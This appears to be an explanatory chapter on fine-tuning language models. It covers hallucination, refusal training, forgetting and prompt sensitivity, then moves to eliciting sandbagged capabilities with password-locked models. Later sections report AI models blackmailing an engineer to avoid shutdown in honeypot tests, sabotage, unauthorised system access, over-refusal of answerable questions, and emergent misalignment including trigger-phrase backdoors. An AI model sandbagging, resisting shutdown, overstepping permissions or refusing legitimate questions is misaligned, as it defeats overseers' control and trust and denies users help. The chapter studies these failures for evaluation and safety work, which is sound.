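If a training example states a fact the base model never learned, the loss pushes the model to produce an answer it has no basis for. Researchers suspected that this teaches the model to make things up more generally, which they call hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

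The researchers first tested what the model knew. For each factual question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, then collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of these 170 answers was correct, they classified the fact as unknown. 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown, including the location of a place called Benedict.

They then trained the model on datasets of the same size but with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when training stopped at the best point (after five to ten passes) and after 50 passes.

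| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the well-known ones wrong. Long training alone can't be the reason, because 50 passes over familiar facts did almost no harm. The researchers also fitted a simple formula to results from all their datasets:

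accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Each increase of 0.1 in u is associated with a loss of 0.83 points, and each increase of 0.1 in k with a gain of 0.73 points.

The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. A learned habit of guessing would fit this result, but the model may instead be inserting newly learned answers where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that these answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The experiment can't separate a habit of guessing from interference with old knowledge, because every question required an answer.

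When fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know harms it, the model starts to miss questions its base version answered correctly, especially late in training. Stopping early helps because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference at the best stopping point, but it prevented most of the harm when training ran longer.

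Training on facts that the model sometimes recalled gave the best overall score, because it improved recall of other such facts. Keeping only the facts that the model always recalls would therefore remove useful examples. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short answers, and note that filtering long answers would need a different way of comparing the model's samples with the reference.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

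Replacing answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know" keeps the questions in the dataset but trains the model to admit when it doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues did this to a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model, accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and stayed there after 50 passes through the data.

But the model now answered only 58.7% of the questions. Multiplying the two figures shows that it answered 36.3% of all questions correctly, down from 43.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. Many users would accept that trade-off, but the model withheld some answers it would have got right.

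Later methods work similarly and have the same difficulty. *KARL* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which samples several answers to each question and relabels the questions whose answers are inconsistent. The paper argues that models trained on these labels with supervised learning mostly memorise patterns of refusal, so they refuse questions they could answer and do poorly on unfamiliar subjects. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) adds that models trained to abstain can also keep inventing answers.

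One reason may be that false answers arise in different ways. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors based on real associations with the subject from errors with no such basis. Training on 1,000 refusals for questions that led to baseless errors taught models to refuse more such questions, but they refused only about 28% of the questions that led to association-based errors. Training directly on the association-based group raised that figure to only 33%. The models' internal states for this group varied too much between subjects for them to learn a general rule.

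A test of refusals therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. UnknownBench pairs the two, and some of its unanswerable questions involve invented concepts or false premises. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the version of a model that refused most often also refused the most unanswerable questions, but it had the lowest precision, meaning a larger share of its refusals were mistakes. Counting only the unanswerable questions would have made it look like the best version.

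### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the tuning examples don't cover, because it changes weights that many abilities share and the training loss measures only performance on those examples. Sun and Dredze found that supervised tuning could make OLMo-1B lose domain knowledge and the ability to do tasks absent from the tuning data. Olmo 3's mathematics score fell with more passes over the tuning data, which was the same kind of forgetting.

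A model's score can drop even when the model hasn't lost an ability. In one experiment, Ettinger and colleagues included a chat template's special tokens in late-stage pretraining data, and the model scored 0 on GSM8K instead of 49.4. It had begun to print the special tokens in its answers, which mostly disrupted the software that extracts the final number. With the same template written in ordinary text, the model scored 46.0. T0's apparent weakness at sentence completion also depended largely on the instruction in the prompt.

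The first step after a score falls is to read some of the answers. If they are correct but in the wrong format, the developer can change the prompt or the scoring. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt may also restore the score, which would show that the knowledge is still there. If neither works, the model has probably lost some knowledge, or at least that knowledge has become much harder to elicit.

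To reduce forgetting, a developer can make fewer passes over the training data, include examples of the abilities that matter, train on the model's own outputs, or use a loss that keeps the model near its base version, as Ambient SFT does. With any of these methods, the developer needs to test the abilities at risk before tuning begins, so that the tuned model's scores can be compared with the base model's.

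### Incomplete learning

A model can also fail on the examples it was tuned on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned training examples from ten datasets into multiple-choice questions, with the original response as the correct option. After each tuned model's loss had stopped falling, they tested it five times on each question and counted the example as unlearned if it never chose the correct option. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

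This figure depends heavily on the test. A model that guessed at random among four options would miss all five times on only 24% of questions, so some examples may pass without the model having learned them. The test may also fail examples a model has learned, because the models were trained to write responses, and one might write the right response yet choose the wrong option. The result is better evidence that some examples stay difficult than of how many do.

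Xue and colleagues propose five causes and tested a remedy for each.

| Cause | How to detect it | Remedy | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks background knowledge | It fails repeatedly on the underlying facts before tuning | More pretraining on documents about them | 9.4 to 14.1 |
| The example contradicts what the base model learned | It gives a different answer with high confidence | More pretraining on reliable sources | 1.6 to 2.8 |
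| Training examples contradict one another | Near-identical requests have different answers | Remove the wrong ones and put the rest in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later data overwrites earlier data | Accuracy changes when the datasets swap places | Shuffle everything and repeat examples that slip | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Accuracy is still rising when training stops | Train until validation results stop improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

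The gains come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the causes. An improvement also doesn't prove that any one example was diagnosed correctly, because more text about medicine would probably help a medical model whatever its fault was. A more informative result is that extra passes of fine-tuning barely helped where the base model lacked background knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues' results make that distinction more important. A developer can reasonably keep training on unlearned examples if they are rare patterns in a familiar subject. If they are unknown facts, the extra passes may teach them but make the model forget facts it already knew. The developer should check what the base model knows about the failed examples before choosing a remedy, and may do better to remove some of them.

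### Sensitivity to wording

People phrase the same request in many ways, and a tuned model may have been trained on only one of them. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run used a single instruction, either a short one or one with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested each model with ten other wordings, scored its ranking quality from 0 to 1 on each, and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores.

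| Model | Average score before tuning | Sensitivity before tuning | Sensitivity after the short instruction | Sensitivity after the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.375 | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.638 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.710 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Before tuning, the smallest model scored anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. Tuning cut the two smaller models' sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71%. The largest model was already fairly stable, and its change in sensitivity was not distinguishable from zero under either training instruction. The difference between the two instructions' effects was distinguishable from zero, however, and had the same sign in all three training runs.

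This effect may not show up in an average score. Training with the detailed instruction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.710 to 0.729, but its score with the plainest wording, a question about whether the passage answers the query, fell from 0.702 to 0.690. A developer who tested only the training instruction would have missed this drop.

The pattern may not hold for other models. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral 7B showed none. Choi also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions and taught them one narrow task. Sun and Dredze, who started from a base model, found that models were highly sensitive to the prompt after supervised tuning, though less so with more pretraining.

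The scoring method can also change the conclusion. On a product-search task, sensitivity rose from 0.012 to between 0.014 and 0.017 when the tuned 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its answer, but barely changed when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and more than 99% of the written answers were valid, so formatting mistakes can't explain the difference.

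If a model is too sensitive to wording, the obvious remedy is to vary the instructions in the training data. Choi describes several methods for this, including one that changes the prompt during training. The variations must keep the task the same. Choi checked his test wordings by hand, because a paraphrase that adds a requirement would make a stable model look unreliable.

### Choosing the next test

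These failures can look alike in a single score, so a developer needs another test to tell them apart before changing the data or the training. The table leaves out unwanted changes in the model's character, which need separate tests.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of a point or two on one test | Chance | Run both models again several times |
| IFEval improves but IFBench doesn't | Training on a narrow set of constraints | Try new constraints and new numbers |
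| Judges prefer the model but accuracy is flat | Imitated style | Have experts or a program mark difficult questions |
| The model misses facts its base version knew | Unknown facts in the data, with too many passes | Test an earlier checkpoint, then retrain without those facts |
| The model refuses questions it could answer | Too much training on refusals | Count refusals separately for answerable and unanswerable questions |
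| A score falls on a task absent from the data | Forgetting or a change of format | Read the answers and try a prompt with worked examples |
| The model fails on its own training examples | Missing knowledge, contradictions or too little training | Test the base model on them and look for conflicting answers |
| Results change when the request is reworded | Training on too few wordings | Try ten paraphrases and a second scoring method |

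## Fine-tuning to reveal capabilities that ordinary tests miss

Developers usually test a tuned model to see whether it has improved, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the most the model could do. A low score is poor evidence of that limit, because the test may have failed to draw out an ability the model has. This can happen for trivial reasons. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

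In their terms, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. Failed prompts never prove that a capability is absent, because another might succeed.

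Evaluators worry most about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to emit less during emissions tests, or a model could start sandbagging without anyone intending it.

### Fine-tuning as a measuring tool

An evaluator can train a copy of the model to do the task instead of searching for the right prompt. The evaluator splits a set of problems in two, collects correct answers to a few problems in one part, trains the copy on these demonstrations, and tests it on the other part. The demonstrations may come from people or from a stronger model.

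Suppose fine-tuning on three demonstrations raises a model's score on new problems from 10% to 60%. The model probably had most of the skill already, because three examples could hardly have taught it. If the score stays at 10%, that is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably this kind of training reveals abilities that a model has. To measure that reliability, researchers need models that they already know have hidden abilities.

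### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models on purpose. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write good solutions when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor solutions of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The score with the password measures what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would find. If these scores were 60% and 10%, an elicitation method that reached 50% without the password would have recovered four-fifths of the hidden performance.

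They did the same for competition mathematics, MMLU's multiple-choice questions and code critiques, in which the model explains what is wrong with a program. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test, so memorised answers can't explain the recovery.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer, which conveys at most two bits when there are four options, is less informative and easier to memorise than a full response.

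Training on good demonstrations did not always recover the full ability. On code critiques, scores after training on reference critiques levelled off well below the score with the password. Training on critiques from the strongest version of the model closed the gap. A correct demonstration can evidently still be hard for the model to imitate, in which case the test understates the model's ability.

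Recovery also spread from one area to others. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the model did as well in the other areas as if it had been trained on all of them. Training on programming unlocked mathematics and vice versa, though the spread between MMLU subjects was less even. Recovery often spread even when each area had its own password, but those locks were weaker to begin with. The researchers tentatively suggest that the general difference between right and wrong answers is more prominent inside the model than the difference within a single subject, such as biology.

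Fine-tuning revealed less of the models' hidden ability when the demonstrations were weak. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes. The trained models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below what they scored with the password, and adding more of these examples did not help. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of real evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

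### Models that are harder to unlock

Because a password lock might be easy to undo, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a more resistant kind of model using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen inputs. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, neither of which changes the weights. Prompting included, for example, giving the model worked examples or the first words of its answer. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it runs.

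On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

Later results complicate that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, retested Mistral models of both kinds from that study. They fine-tuned each model on a few correct demonstrations in five separate runs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

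| Model | Five worked examples in the prompt | First words supplied | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

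On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt did much better than training. This is consistent with the results of Greenblatt and colleagues, who needed hundreds of demonstrations only for multiple-choice questions. But an evaluator who ran only one small fine-tune could have concluded that the ability was missing.

The best method also varied by model when Niyigaba and colleagues simply instructed newer models to underperform on MMLU. Worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, while LoRA averaged 57%. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3 averaged 64%, but its results varied by 19 points between runs. With Mistral-24B, worked examples lowered the score from 24% to 16%, while LoRA raised it to 65%.

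The researchers got steadier results by training only a few parameters, attached to the attention heads whose connections with other heads weakened most when the model underperformed. That method averaged 70% on Qwen3 and varied by 1.3 points. Evaluators who use ordinary fine-tuning should at least repeat it several times and try prompting.

### A blind test

In those experiments, the researchers knew that each model had something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to work out which ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training any of them, and two once it could fine-tune them.

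The team picked a problem that a model had struggled with, trained the model for many passes on one correct solution by Anthropic's Claude, and kept the checkpoint with the largest gain. Cedar, a sandbagging model, underperformed on many tasks, and this training always raised its score above the level it reached with its password. Oak, the other sandbagging model, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The team ran out of time to train on those and did not detect Oak's sandbagging. A later check showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

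Training on a single solution to a science question improved Cedar's performance on several other tests, but training on other tasks barely improved Oak's performance on hacking challenges. An evaluator who can't get demonstrations of the task itself may therefore miss an ability that is hidden only on that kind of task.

Fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. One gained ten points on GPQA, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it of sandbagging. The model may have had an ability that the ordinary prompt didn't bring out. An evaluator would want to know about that ability even though nobody had hidden it.

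Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score can also create an apparent gain. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of five points. If ten checkpoints had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best score would be about eight points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the inflation is probably smaller in practice. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of questions would remove it.

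### Mistaking teaching for elicitation

Some gains come from what the demonstration teaches the model. In the auditing game, one example of a tic-tac-toe game brought most models close to 100%, including those that weren't sandbagging. Their opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the game it had seen. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the gain might wrongly conclude that all these models had been sandbagging.

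Cedar also reached 100% at tic-tac-toe after training on the science question alone. That example contained no moves to copy, so the gain is much better evidence that Cedar could already play.

Oak's results are harder to interpret. Its password raised its score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, and the demonstration raised it by about 35. Oak may have gained the extra 22 or so points by learning something new from the demonstration, or the password may not have brought out everything Oak could already do.

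An evaluator can check whether fine-tuning taught an ability or revealed an existing one by using test problems that a model can't solve by copying the demonstrations, such as games against an opponent that varies its moves. The evaluator can also train a weaker model on the same demonstrations. If it improves just as much, the demonstrations may have taught the ability, although the weaker model may also have had it without showing it. Excess description length, a measure from Donoway and colleagues, and the number of trained parameters can help show how much information the training had to add.

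The mistake matters less when the evaluator is estimating a dangerous ability, because an estimate that is too high errs on the side of caution. An evaluator investigating whether a developer trained a model to conceal something could end up accusing an innocent developer.

### Do artificial locks resemble natural ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial locks because they knew of only a few natural cases in which testers failed to bring out an ability that a model had. They give several reasons why naturally hidden abilities might be harder to bring out. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in complicated ways. They had also specially trained most of their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to bring out.

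Some checks suggest that the locks were fragile. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked models' share of correct answers, though not enough to explain the main results. In a toy experiment, small models trained with a lock from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked only afterwards, though still not many.

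Another experiment replaced the password with a signal closer to what a model might meet in ordinary use. Researchers trained a model to do well on mathematics problems in English and badly on problems in Spanish with a different notation. Training on a few Spanish demonstrations removed the poor performance as easily as it had in the password experiment.

Sun and Dredze found a more natural case in OLMo-1B. Tuning it on 6,000 entailment examples brought out something useful that prompting had missed. They did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, and the model was small. Still, it would be unsafe to assume from the password experiments that four demonstrations are enough to reveal every hidden ability.

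Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that training should need few examples to stop deliberate sandbagging, whatever made the model underperform, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. Fine-tuning's success with several kinds of artificial lock makes this more plausible. But tests on these locks can only show recovery up to a level that someone has already seen the model reach, so they can't cover abilities that nobody knows how to bring out.

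### When the result gives an upper bound

Failing to find an ability in testing is reassuring only if the evaluator can argue that the model won't do better in deployment. Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as a way to produce an upper bound on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as how many security holes the model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator picks a similar but safer task, finds the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates.

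The bound has to cover what people might do with the model, so the testers who stand in for possible attackers need at least as much skill and effort as those attackers. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an expert attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. They counted abilities that the training added as well as those it revealed, because an attacker could add them too.

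On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability. To help separate the two, they also tested a version trained only to stop refusing. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused, supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions did not improve it. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

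According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training did not bring the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level in either area. Such a conclusion can become outdated because, as Redwood Research points out, no team can try everything that others may later do to improve an openly available model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve.

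The bound must also hold for a model that behaves differently in use than in testing. The evaluator has to show that any underperformance on the test would also appear in the training examples, that training penalises it there, and that training removes it. Each step can fail. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is left out of training. Oak shows that a model can underperform this selectively. A model might also recognise that it did not write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

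### When nobody can write good demonstrations

Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do. Human experts can often meet this standard by working slowly, for instance by spending a week on something the model does in five minutes. This fails if the model is far better than they are or works best in ways that wouldn't occur to them. Redwood Research gives the example of AI agents that checked their scores on a set of research tasks about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to copy people could have made them worse.

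Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with Llama 7B is a small version of this problem. The demonstrator was worse than the model, training recovered only part of the ability, and extra examples didn't make up the difference. If the researchers had not known the password, they could not have told from the result how much ability was still missing. The score after training is then a lower bound on what the model can do, and it can't show that the model is safe. If people can still recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning may recover more.

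## Steering a model's behaviour and values by example

Developers fine-tune the model they release to change how it tends to behave, including how it talks, what it refuses and whether it admits a mistake. Evaluators also use fine-tuning, on a copy of a model, to find out what it can do.

A dataset may contain a few thousand refusals, but users will send millions of requests that resemble none of them. The developer needs the model to generalise from these examples without also refusing harmless requests. Tone generalises easily, since URIAL's three examples were enough to make a base model talk like an assistant. Values are harder to teach by example, because a model can give the right answer to every training example for the wrong reason.

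### One request, three answers

Suppose a user's father has dementia and keeps sending money to scammers. The user asks how to get into his online banking without him knowing. The developer doesn't want the model to help with secret access, and could demonstrate this with several different example responses.

The shortest response is "I can't help with that." A model trained on this example might learn to refuse requests for secret access, requests that mention online banking, or anything a worried relative asks about money. These rules all fit the example equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its earlier training and on the other examples.

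A longer refusal could explain that the money is the father's and that he hasn't agreed to let anyone else into the account. The same reason applies to requests that share no words with this one, such as how to read a housemate's diary unnoticed, but not to a request from a daughter whose father has authorised her to manage his account. However, the model may learn only to add a sentence about consent to its refusals.

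The developer could also write a safe partial answer that declines to help with the secret login but suggests calling the bank's fraud team and asking a solicitor about power of attorney. This teaches the model to separate a harmful method from a reasonable goal. The answer is also longer than a bare refusal, so it carries more weight if the program averages the loss over tokens. However, the model may learn to give partial answers to every dangerous request, including those where even a partial answer is dangerous.

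The diary and the authorised daughter make good test cases. A model that has learned about consent should refuse the first request and help with the second, while one that has learned to avoid online banking would probably do the opposite. Testing with more requests like the training example would not reveal the difference. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so the developer should repeat these tests after every later fine-tuning run.

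### Training Claude on ethical dilemmas

Anthropic faced this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, these models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model handles email for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

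Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in three scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They call these tests honeypots because each offers the model a tempting way to misbehave. Before the new training, the average rate of misbehaviour was 22%.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

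They first tried training on cases like the test, generating new honeypots and fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They then had the model answer such honeypots again with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective instruction told it to be transparent, to argue openly against rules it found unjust and to leave the final decision to people. They deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to answer this way without it.

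The most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", gave the dilemma to the user. In these chats, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave advice. To create them, the researchers:

1. divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, into short sections;
2. generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content;
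3. had Sonnet 4 draft the user's message;
4. had it review and improve that message;
5. generated a response, using an added instruction to follow the constitution;
6. had Sonnet 4 rewrite the response with the relevant section of the constitution in its context.

The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots after each kind of training.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
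|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers written with the best added instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without step 6 | not reported | 19% |
| Difficult advice, all steps | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues' summary gives the last figure as zero, but they also say that step 6 reduced misbehaviour 19-fold, which implies 1%.

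The advice dataset matched the larger honeypot set with about 1/28 as many tokens, although its chats contained no tools and never put the assistant itself in a dilemma. In the Kyle scenario, the model trained on this dataset listed five options, including blackmail, which it rejected as a violation of Kyle's privacy. It accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

Without the final rewrite, the ethics advice data lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%. Sonnet 4 also wrote the good answers, so it could already produce them when given the constitution. Training made it more likely to produce them without the constitution, which looks more like steering than teaching a new ability.

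### Passing the test without fixing the problem

An automated audit also covered a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Training on honeypots like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit's measures. The model trained on difficult advice showed the least misaligned behaviour by the audit's overall score.

Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

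Training on a test makes it less useful as a warning, because the score improves whether or not the developer has fixed the wider problem. Improving a known score can also now be automated. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure and found training fixes that improved results on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. To find out how far such a fix generalises, a developer needs tests whose scores the researcher, human or AI, did not try to improve.

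### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents written by a language model, such as discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them a short round of ordinary chat training. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, and the training started from a base model, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

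About 12,000 of the stories showed good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The narration described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

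The documents taught the constitution's content better than chats with the same information. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and this difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

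The improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Another experiment added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the reinforcement learning tasks. The tools were useless for the tasks, but honeypot results improved slightly faster, probably because the training covered a wider range of situations.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a less encouraging result. The researchers started with three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action and another on the same number about AIs that chose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three in reasoning, using supervised and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

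On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored similarly, and both scored at least as high as the model trained on neither. The model trained on good AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

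Lack of data doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI's results differed from Anthropic's, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens for each set of documents and Anthropic's 12,000 psychological stories had about 30 million. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so explaining a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will spread. But the documents described AIs in general rather than the character the model was supposed to have. OpenAI's later training also covered mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, while Anthropic's targeted harmlessness.

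The OpenAI team adds that such documents may make a model better at recognising tests without making it better behaved. This could also affect Anthropic's results. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model can't have remembered it but might still have recognised it as artificial.

### Why good results and poor generalisation can both be true

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

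Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this and include several examples of poor generalisation. Ten thousand demonstrations of good behaviour hardly helped even on very similar tests, and better demonstrations of the same kind fixed the model's behaviour on the honeypot tests but not in the audit. The advice data worked much better, but the researchers found it only after trying many datasets. They also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

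Later events justified this caution. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues reported that Anthropic had used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that a model can do well on honeypots and still behave badly in a different setting, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

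### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can spread much further than a developer expects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each example, the user asked for ordinary help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI.

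The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions. It told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, which is a better estimate of how often the behaviour appeared.

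The researchers used several controls to find out which part of the data caused the misalignment. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned, so programming data in general was not the cause. A model trained on the same insecure code also stayed aligned when the users in the data had asked for it for a computer security class. The misalignment apparently came from examples in which the assistant harmed someone who trusted it.

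A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so far more often than the insecure-code model but rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so training on insecure code had done more than remove refusals. Another model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It later gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

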